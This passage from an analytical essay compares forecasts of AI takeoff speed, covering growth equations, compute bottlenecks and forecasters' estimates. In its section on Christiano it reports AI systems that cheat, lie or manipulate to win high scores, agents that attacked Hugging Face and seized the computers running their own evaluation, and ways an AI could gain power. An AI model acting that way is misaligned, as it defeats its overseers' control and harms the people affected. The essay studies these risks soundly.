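Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 that people overrate economic output as a measure of takeoff. He cares most about when people lose the ability to prevent a disaster, which may happen before output changes much. For instance, someone who used AI for hacking, persuasion or weapons design could gain a lot of power while adding little to the economy. His own estimate of the chance of fast takeoff depended on the definition. It was about 70% in the intuitive sense and about 85% by Christiano's definition.

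One reason for the gap is that a four-year doubling requires more than capable AI. Companies have to turn the AI into products, customers have to want them, and regulators have to allow them. All this has to happen early enough to leave four years of growth before much stronger AI arrives. Output must also double within one year at some point, which won't happen if AI kills everyone first.

Price statistics cause a further problem. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100 and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper. The basket now costs $55. If AI instead makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50. The second AI is vastly more productive at the things it can do, but measured output looks much the same in both cases because the other half of the basket makes up most of the price.

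The definition can fail even when AI improves at a constant rate. This happens if AI's output quadruples every year, instead of tripling as in the example of a slow takeoff that looks fast. As in that example, AI starts by producing 1 unit out of the economy's 100, and everything else stays constant.

| Year | AI's output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 103 |
| 2 | 16 | 115 |
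| 3 | 64 | 163 |
| 4 | 256 | 355 |

The first one-year doubling begins about 2.8 years in, when total output is about 149. Output grew by only half over the four years before that, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. If AI's output were multiplied by 2.5 each year instead, total output would nearly triple in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be slow. The dividing line between fast and slow is slightly less than a tripling of AI's output each year. Neither economy contains a jump, so the definition distinguishes them here by speed.

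Hanson is one of the best-known gradualists, but his forecast would probably count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition. If a new sector doubles its output every month, it grows from 1% of the economy to half of it in about seven months. That would leave no time for a four-year doubling of the economy unless the new sector grew much more slowly at first.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption

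Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect gradual change because they think AI may take a long time to put to use, even if AI methods advance quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal but over decades. They distinguish progress in methods from three slower steps, in which developers build useful products, individuals decide to use them, and organisations rearrange their work around AI as it spreads through the economy.

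Electric power is their main historical example. Early factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained very little. The large gains came only after owners redesigned whole factories around the flow of production, using many small motors instead of a central shaft. They also had to train workers and managers to run the factories differently. This took about forty years.

Safety concerns also slow adoption. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after promising results in its own tests. In hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the doctor probably suspected an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such problems to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes are costly,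 since hospitals and regulators have good reason to wait for proof.

They are also cautious about apparently rapid adoption, which looks much faster when measured by users than by working hours. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends mainly on the continuity assumption about adoption. A sudden improvement in AI would not refute them, because hospitals, courts and power companies would still take years to rely on it. Yudkowsky partly agrees. In his debate with Christiano, he said that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delays were bureaucratic. But he concludes that there will be no economic warning, because growth will continue normally until an AI can get round the bureaucracy.

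The two sides disagree about whether AI needs anyone's permission to become powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for an AI that acts as a doctor or a judge, but much weaker for AI research, where the company that builds the AI is also the first to use it, can test new methods within days and needs no regulator's approval for internal use. An automated research programme could therefore advance a long way while most organisations were still deciding whether to adopt the previous year's model.

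Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, predicts a series of disruptions instead of one decisive moment. This is more gradual than a single break, but each disruption could still be abrupt. For example, AI might take over programming one year and laboratory science two years later, and each change could shock the people in that field. The early disruptions would give more warning if they resembled the later ones. A government that had dealt with mass unemployment among programmers would know more about retraining schemes, but probably not much more about controlling an AI that deceives its developers.

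### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, although he speaks only for himself. On 9 November 2026 he opened three evenings of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A transcript appears in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, when anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military.

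He told the audience that he had no quantitative model and that any number would be a subjective opinion. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the true probability was much lower, because he didn't expect them to take the fastest path. He thought much of the risk lay later in the three years, but he saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. The following evening he said six to eighteen months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

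He gave more figures later that month in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which the newsletter thezvi quotes. He saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development continues on its current path and nobody slows down. He said the risk of losing control within the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them much.

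These estimates have risen quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In October 2023, he told Patel that there was a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. Building a Dyson sphere is a somewhat different test from superintelligence, but the difference is too small to explain the change from a 15% chance within about six years to a one-in-three chance within one year.

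His scenario begins inside the AI companies. AI does more and more of the work of developing AI, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of research labour. The field might then make ten years of progress in one year. Companies train the resulting systems to get high scores, and some systems learn to cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

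Christiano illustrates where this could lead with an incident from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. In his view, as he and Wiblin summarise it, this followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, though the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. A far more capable system could do the same on a larger scale, and its developer might not be able to undo the damage. He discusses hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons as ways such a system could gain power outside the company.

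Two developments had changed his mind over the preceding two months. The first was AI's performance in mathematics and computer science. According to BetaKit, he claimed that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. The second was a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. He took it as evidence that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled over six to twelve months, even after allowing for diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Infobae adds that he raised his probability of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, though he described the data as low-confidence.

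He also described how AI could reach superintelligence without further acceleration. If AI advances over the next four years as it has since 2018, he said, the world could have billions of AI systems that think much faster than the best humans and outperform them at everything. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within that time. Doubts about the research feedback loop therefore weaken the case for his one-year scenario much more than the case for his general expectation of superintelligence.

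### Continuity or only the timetable?

Christiano has clearly given up his earlier timetable. He told Patel that the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was that AI had moved "way faster than I anticipated". But almost everything he describes is a faster rate of progress, such as a doubled pace or ten years of progress in one. He attributes this to far more research labour, most of it from AI. His explanation is compatible with ability rising smoothly with inputs, and it doesn't rely on a secret insight or a model suddenly gaining new powers. thezvi similarly finds the world Christiano describes very close to the one he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing.

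He told Patel there was very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth", but he was talking about how well society would cope.

Events have also partly confirmed his expectation of early warnings. In the 2018 essay, he predicted that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where strange things were already happening and people were probably alarmed. In Toronto, he said that the previous few months had brought roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something very bad. Weaker systems have attacked real companies and sped up research before any superintelligence exists, as a gradualist would expect.

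The economic part of his forecast is much more doubtful. Suppose superintelligence arrives in November 2027. For world output to have doubled over the previous four years, it would need to have grown by an average of 19% a year. If it grew by about 3% a year for the first three years, it would have to grow by 83% in the last. So in the scenario to which Christiano gives a one-third chance, superintelligence almost certainly comes before the four-year doubling that he expected somewhat weaker AI to cause.

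This could still count as a slow takeoff under his definition, which compares two doublings of output and doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. For example, the economy might grow by 3% a year until late 2027, then by 30% and 50% in the next two years as businesses slowly adopted the new systems. Output would then have slightly more than doubled in the four years to late 2029. But that growth would come after superintelligence, whereas the 2018 argument was that weaker AI would transform the economy first.

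So for the fastest scenario, he has in effect kept the assumption about ability and inputs but dropped the one about economic effect, along with the expectation that years would separate very powerful AI from incredibly powerful AI. The remaining two thirds of his probability allow for a slower course, in which the economic forecast might still come true.

Hanson expects innovations to spread between AI developers through trade, hiring and imitation, and he is reassured that no developer would keep a lasting lead. Christiano has recently said he worries about innovations spreading through theft, because AI companies' security is too weak to protect a superintelligent model or the methods for building one. If a company paused for safety, a thief with no intention of pausing might catch up, so the lack of a lasting lead would make the danger worse.

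The table compares these positions with the safety plan by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A dash means the argument does not depend on the assumption.

| Position | Ability against inputs | Ability against calendar time | Generality | Economic effect and adoption | Gap between leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Holds | No jump, but growth may suddenly speed up | Holds | No jump, but growth may suddenly speed up | Holds |
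| Christiano, 2018 | Holds | Holds, with about one-third doubt | Allows an early threshold | Holds, with about one-third doubt | Holds |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Holds | No jump, but perhaps ten times the pace | – | Drops it in the fastest scenario | Expects theft to close gaps |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | – | – | – | Holds | – |
| Google DeepMind's safety plan | Holds | Declines to assume it | Holds in part | – | – |

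## How smooth progress could still produce a fast takeoff

Christiano's fastest scenario depends on the research feedback loop, which many writers call *recursive self-improvement*. They call the runaway growth it might produce an *intelligence explosion*. Senior figures at the leading companies take the possibility seriously. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in a paper called *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

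Better AI adds to the research effort, but each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the feedback loop runs away only if the first effect is stronger.

### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for this contest. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. Then

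growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β),

where k is a constant that sets the starting pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how effective extra effort is. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only about half if λ is 0.6, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of software quality cuts the growth rate by about a quarter, unless effort rises to compensate.

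While people do all the research, progress stays steady only if effort keeps growing. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling of effort produces λ ÷ β = 1.5 doublings of software quality, so a field that doubles its effort every year doubles its software quality every eight months. The ratio λ ÷ β, often written r, measures the *returns to research*.

Now suppose AI does all the research, and effort rises in step with A, so that software twice as good supplies twice the effort. Putting A in place of E gives

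growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β).

If λ exceeds β, every improvement makes the next one come faster. Each doubling then takes 2^−(λ − β) times as long as the one before it.

With λ − β = 0.2, that factor is about 0.87. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes about three and a half and the third about three. The times form a geometric series that adds up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 31 months, and in theory the software doubles infinitely many times before then. With λ − β = −0.2, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, so the software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

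| Improvement in software | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 15 months | 20 months | 27 months |
| About 1,000-fold | 23 months | 40 months | 81 months |
| About a million-fold | 29 months | 80 months | 34 years |

All three columns start at the same pace and none contains a jump, so an observer would have trouble telling them apart for the first year. The starting pace matters as much as the exponents. If the first doubling took one month instead of four, the whole accelerating series would fit into less than eight months.

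According to a passage quoted in *The AI explosion might never happen*, software progress runs away if r is above 1, and below some threshold the result is a "software fizzle" of slower and slower doublings. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from empirical evidence that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns and speed up AI progress significantly. The equation doesn't support a much stronger conclusion, because estimates of λ or β could easily be off by 0.2, an error that can turn an explosion into a fizzle.

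### What would stop the acceleration

The algebra implies infinite doublings, but these could not happen in practice. According to the passage on the software fizzle, returns to research must get worse at some point, after which progress slows. Any given task presumably requires some minimum amount of computation, however clever the program. But that limit could be a long way off. By the time progress in the accelerating example slows for lack of ideas, software might already be a thousand times better than today's while running on the same chips.

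Computing power could bite much sooner. AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and a company can copy its researchers much more easily than its data centres. One way to represent this is to split research effort into two parts:

E = (research labour)^α × (computing power for experiments)^(1 − α).

If AI labour rises in step with A while the stock of chips stays fixed, the exponent in the growth equation changes from λ − β to αλ − β. With the earlier values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and with labour and chips mattering equally (α = 0.5), the exponent falls from 0.2 to −0.1, so the growth rate falls over time instead of rising. At these values of λ and β, α has to be above two thirds for software alone to produce runaway growth. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how fast ideas get harder to find and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree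 about whether good ideas or chips are scarcer.

The stock of chips could also grow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves only software. In the second, it also improves chip technology, and in the third, the "full-stack" loop, it improves chip production as well. Either of the wider loops could keep accelerating progress even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. They would presumably take longer to get going, since somebody has to make and install the new chips.

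Another constraint is the *generation time*, which is how long it takes to go once around the loop. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. In the accelerating example, the doubling time shrinks to one month after about two years. If developers need at least a month to train and test each new model, generations can't arrive any faster after that.

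The factor by which each generation of AI improves on the last might still grow. Ord identifies a neglected class of growth paths like this, which are faster than exponential but never reach infinity in finite time. Such a path could be nearly as bad for people living through it as one that does, because AI could still pass far beyond human ability in the first year.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

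Tom Davidson made a much fuller version of this argument in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He defines takeoff as the period between AI being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to automate all of them. He counts a task only if organisations would find it profitable to make the changes needed to automate it and could make them within a year. Even the starting point would be an enormous change, because workers receive about half of the world's annual output of about $100 trillion, so AI able to do a fifth of their work could add about $10 trillion a year.

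Davidson treated takeoff as a distance to be covered at some speed. He measured the distance in *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the quality of the software. His best guess was that training AI to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them, but he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible.

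The speed depends on how quickly software improves, chips get cheaper and companies increase their spending on training. Without help from AI, he expected effective compute to grow about threefold a year and cross the gap in about eight years. In a more careful simulation with more bottlenecks, that took twelve years. When he let AI automate part of the research and the economy, takeoff took five years. He then ran the simulation many times with varying inputs, and the median was about three years, partly because AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

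The table gives the chance that takeoff finishes within a given time, first from the simulation and then in Davidson's own judgement.

| Chance | Simulation | Davidson's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

He thought the whole transition had about a 10% chance of taking less than four months. His estimates were more spread out than the simulation's results because he adjusted them by eye for factors he had left out of it. Some of these, such as certain kinds of jump, would make takeoff faster, while others, such as delays in training and deploying new systems, would make it slower. He expected the further step to superintelligence to be quick because AGI would increase software research effort more than tenfold.

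Davidson built smoothness into the model. He assumed that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020, and that every idea since then reduces that amount. The model leaves out the possibility of a new kind of AI, as opposed to a better version of the current kind. He also assumed that capabilities improve continuously with software research, and he interpolated between 20% and 100% of tasks. The model can therefore represent a sudden gain in general ability only as a small gap between those two points. If the gap is tenfold instead of 10,000-fold, a company that suddenly puts a much larger share of the world's chips into one training run could cross most of it at once.

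Davidson's model is good evidence that a continuous takeoff could be short, but it provides no evidence that takeoff will be continuous. Davidson also warned that the model cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at deception, the kind of ability safety researchers would most like to forecast.

A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the writer Scott Alexander's assessment of the inputs to Davidson's model and to the earlier Ajeya Cotra model it extended. According to Alexander, both came close on spending and the price of computing power but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which turned out to be 200% a year instead of 30%. The 30% fits Cotra better than Davidson, whose report had software quality doubling about once a year. Davidson's lower estimate still made his takeoff look slower than it should have, because a quantity that triples every year covers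 a 10,000-fold gap in a little over eight years with no help from chips or spending, while one that doubles needs more than thirteen.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, puts dates on this process. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication, and others on the team had later dates. The post suggests reading the scenario as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like".

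The group's later model divides the automation of research into coding, which comes first, and *research taste*, the skill of telling which experiments are worth running. It forecasts three milestones:

- **Automated Coder**: the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher**: a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
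- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI**: AI is better than top human experts at virtually every task, and could automate all white-collar work.

These definitions are concrete because they are based on what a company would give up. They also don't require a date on which AI becomes "human-level".

The forecasts changed considerably during 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to 75%. Meanwhile, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

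The group also changed how it estimated that date. It had been extrapolating the length of coding task that AI can complete, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what length would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer *coding uplift*, which is how many times as fast engineers at AI companies work with AI as without it. They subtract 1 from the uplift, find how quickly the remainder doubles and project it forward. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, and the remaining 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast after six months and three times as fast after a year.

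The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their individual estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Lifland as saying that his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

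METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration, which puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. They stress that making all of AI progress 1.7 times as fast is a bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. This is because, in the growth equation, if λ is 0.6, effort has to rise about 2.4-fold to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

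They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
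| Davidson's simpler model of a software explosion, assuming one happens | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the methods use data from Anthropic, much of it the company's own account of its work, so an error there would affect several rows of the table. The February date comes from filtering the model's runs. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, an acceleration this large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance, so the filter discards nearly all the runs and the date depends on a few unusual ones. When Lifland and colleagues also required a smaller acceleration of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later.

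To their credit, they treat the surprise as a sign that their model was wrong and look for the fault, though they reached no firm conclusion. A model that has just missed badly is an unreliable guide to the following twelve months, and it could be wrong in either direction. The report that surprised them also lacks evidence where they would most need it, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Zvi expects rapid progress but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

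### Is the loop strong enough?

The futurist Ramez Naam expects very rapid AI progress but doubts that it will run away. In September 2026 he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. As a rough illustration, suppose that each gain in a self-sustaining loop produces another of equal size. In a loop one fifth as strong, a 10% improvement leads to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, with the gains shrinking toward zero and adding up to 12.5%.

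Part of the disagreement is over what counts as self-improvement. Naam distinguishes five types, from AI that makes human researchers more productive to a runaway loop, and refers readers to a broader guide by Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). Naam accepts that AI already helps researchers and that strong models can improve weaker ones. He expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doesn't think it will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

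His main evidence is how often AI finishes real research tasks alone. OpenAI's models did so only 86% of the time, even when the task would take a person less than 15 minutes. If an eight-hour project consisted of 32 such tasks, and failing any of them ruined it, AI would complete fewer than one project in a hundred. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the true figure should be better, but a loop with no people in it has to complete projects lasting weeks.

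Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extends the comparison to newer data. At a success rate of 80%, AI could handle research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates projected from benchmarks were 33 to 41 times longer, and those in the original *AI 2027* were more than 100 times longer. He adds that the gap is growing.

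This is a serious problem for anyone who reads benchmark scores as a measure of autonomous research, but less of one for the claim that AI has already sped research up. A researcher who has to step in every half hour to get her AI assistant unstuck may still get twice as much done as she would without it. So a 1.7-fold acceleration and a 16-minute task length can both be true. In the forecast, the acceleration describes how much AI helps now, while the task length bears on how soon AI could do research without people, at which point research effort would begin to rise in step with A.

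Companies might try to make up for weak AI researchers by running many of them. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that this works well for solving many problems quickly but badly for solving harder ones, where the gains from extra agents fall off fast and may stop altogether. That would make λ in the growth equation small for effort that comes from more copies of the same model. It would weaken forecasts that rely on billions of today's AI systems, but it has little bearing on what a smaller number of better ones could do.

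The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a different objection, summarised in the economics writer Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of the loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

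The rising effort needed for each improvement shows only that β is above zero, which doesn't rule out an explosion, because an explosion requires only that β be below λ. In the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, people have to increase their effort by almost 60% for every doubling of software quality to keep the pace constant, yet progress in the same software explodes once AI takes over the work. An estimate that puts β above λ would count heavily against an explosion.

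Their work is a bigger problem for the evidence of an acceleration caused by AI. According to Naam, they find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster progress, though they leave open how much came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but companies can also spend more on staff, experiments and data. If that spending explains most of the speedup, the 1.7-fold figure is too high, and so is nearly everything Lifland and colleagues calculate from it.

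On the other side, Noahpinion quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is much like mathematics, where AI has recently made startling progress. He argues that in both fields AI can check many of its answers, practise thousands of times and gain a lot by patiently combining known ideas. He adds that AI works at about ten times human speed and doesn't stop for nights or weekends, so each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much in a week as a person. The arithmetic is about right, since a full week has roughly four times as many hours as a working week.

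But a mathematician can check a proof without a data centre, whereas testing whether a new training method works on a large model requires training a large model, and even the 50-fold researcher has to wait for the result. Patel's argument is strongest for improvements that developers can test with little compute on small models and then apply to large ones. One of the main questions the two sides would need to answer is how many of the important improvements are of this kind.

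### If the automated share of research jumps

All these models need to specify how the automated share of research grows. Davidson interpolates it, and the AI Futures Project extrapolates it from trends. The share could instead rise suddenly, for example if a new AI system had research taste that its predecessors lacked.

Suppose research consists of many tasks that must all be done, AI finishes the automated ones almost instantly, and people divide their time among the rest. If AI does a share s of the work, the team gets through research 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast. The table shows this speedup and how much faster software improves when λ is 0.6.

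| Share automated | Research speed | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.0 |
| 99% | 100 | 15.8 |

If a new model raised the automated share from 80% to 95%, the pace of progress would more than double overnight. The new researchers would start from the same software and improve it faster. In the terms used for the invented test scores, a jump in the automated share would cause a change of slope in software quality.

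A jump would remove the warning period from the forecasts. Extrapolating coding uplift works only if next year's automation resembles this year's, so it would miss the jump until after it had happened. The interval between the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher could shrink to nothing if one model crossed both thresholds. In Davidson's model, AI research would go from partly to fully automated over a much shorter distance than his interpolation allows, and the fastest takeoffs in his table would become more likely.

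The table also shows how automation could stall. While people still do 5% of the tasks, research can't go more than 20 times as fast, however good AI becomes at the other 95%. The economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to the whole economy, which he compares to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link (Jones 2026, *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*). Machines' tasks are held back by the tasks that still depend on people, who improve slowly. He expects this to delay AI's effects but not prevent them. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and he thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates almost every weak link.

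Weak links make the last few per cent of automation unusually important. A company could go from 50% to 95% automation over several years, see its progress speed up fourfold, and reasonably conclude that it understood the trend. Automating the final 5% would then remove the human limit, and only chips, experiment time and the supply of ideas would still limit progress. Gradual automation up to 95% is therefore poor evidence that the last step will be gradual too.

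Even a jump to full automation would not guarantee an explosion. It would raise the pace of progress at once, but λ and β would still determine what happened next. If β is larger than λ, the pace peaks when the last human task is automated and declines from then on. The peak might still be high enough, and the decline slow enough, for the first year to bring many years' worth of ordinary progress.

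## The case that AI ability will jump

Davidson and the AI Futures Project model AI as taking over research step by step. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect a more sudden change, because they think the most important abilities arrive together. In their view, a core of general reasoning lets a mind work in almost any field, so they expect the jump mainly in generality.

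### A core of general reasoning

People who expect a jump mainly cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In a published 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans. People with the same kind of brain later built nuclear plants, which takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and other skills that none of our distant ancestors practised. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it can't have added very many in the time available. Yudkowsky infers that a small change to an ape's brain can let it master many new fields at once, and that AI developers could come across a similar change.

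Astral Codex Ten draws the comparison with brain size. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first produced a cleverer animal, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. If AI works like this, developers could enlarge their models many times with modest gains, then make an enormous gain the next time.

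Yudkowsky described the AI models of 2021 as shallowly general. They had learned vast numbers of simple patterns from huge datasets, so they could cover many subjects but not reason deeply about any of them. He accepted that this approach might achieve a lot. But he thought shallow AI would have to get past regulators before it could transform the economy, and that somebody might well find the core of general intelligence first.

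AI Impacts, which collected arguments for a jump and answered each, discusses a similar argument. If intelligence depends on a single simple algorithm, researchers may find it in one step and gain a great deal at once. The group answers that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps have been rare. It also notes that the algorithm might be deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which developers already use. In that case, most of the remaining work would be adding computing power, which usually brings steadier progress.

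### What natural selection rewarded

Christiano replied to the chimpanzee comparison that evolution never selected for usefulness, whereas AI companies do. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a company that keeps improving its products but sells almost none because it has no sales department. When the chief executive hires a sales team, sales rise to millions. The jump is so large only because the company neglected an obvious improvement for years, which AI companies are unlikely to do.

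AI Impacts infers that someone who selected for the things humans excel at could probably produce humanlike but somewhat less capable creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains. The gap between humans and chimpanzees would then show only that natural selection never favoured anything in between.

Yudkowsky granted that deliberately searching for generality should change the curve at least somewhat. But he thought Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently, and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress.

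Both men accept that a small change in a brain's design can make a huge difference to what an animal can do. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that such changes exist, but poor evidence about when AI developers will find one. If they find it while their models are still weak, the first general models will be feeble and improve from there. Language models seem to fit this pattern, since they could discuss almost any subject long before they could do most jobs. Yudkowsky would object that this is only the shallow kind of generality.

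The evolutionary comparison is even weaker evidence about timing. Humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, which is about 1.4% of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. Astral Codex Ten makes this calculation and calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced", which is right, because there is no reason to expect AI research to follow evolution's proportions.

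People also dispute whether individual intelligence explains human success at all. AI Impacts suggests that groups may deserve much of the credit. Language let people share what they had discovered, so each generation could start with more knowledge than anyone could have worked out alone. If culture explains most of human success, humans could have suddenly achieved much more without each person suddenly becoming much better at thinking. Soares mentions a version of this objection, that nothing that develops within our existing culture could leave us behind as we left the other animals behind, but he declines to argue about it.

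Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain as a guide to future AI, points out in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. So human brains seem to be unusually good at producing culture as well as absorbing it, and something about them must explain why chimpanzees have no comparable culture. This helps Yudkowsky's case, because the small change he has in mind could be what made culture possible.

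The argument from human culture is weaker when applied to AI, because language models have already had much of the benefit of our culture by learning from an enormous quantity of human writing. Another jump of this kind would need a new source, such as AI copies that could pool what they learn far more completely than people can.

AI Impacts also considers an argument from *brain scaling*. If size is the main difference between our brains and those of our evolutionary relatives, adding hardware to AI might bring disproportionate gains. Among people, brain size correlates with intelligence, and fairly small differences in intelligence seem to matter a lot for tasks such as developing new theories in physics. The group replies that if extra hardware were so valuable, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time AI reached any given level. A jump would require the opportunity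 to benefit from extra hardware to appear suddenly, for example if someone found an algorithm that used hardware much better, so the argument from brain scaling depends partly on the argument about a single algorithm.

### Precursors and thresholds

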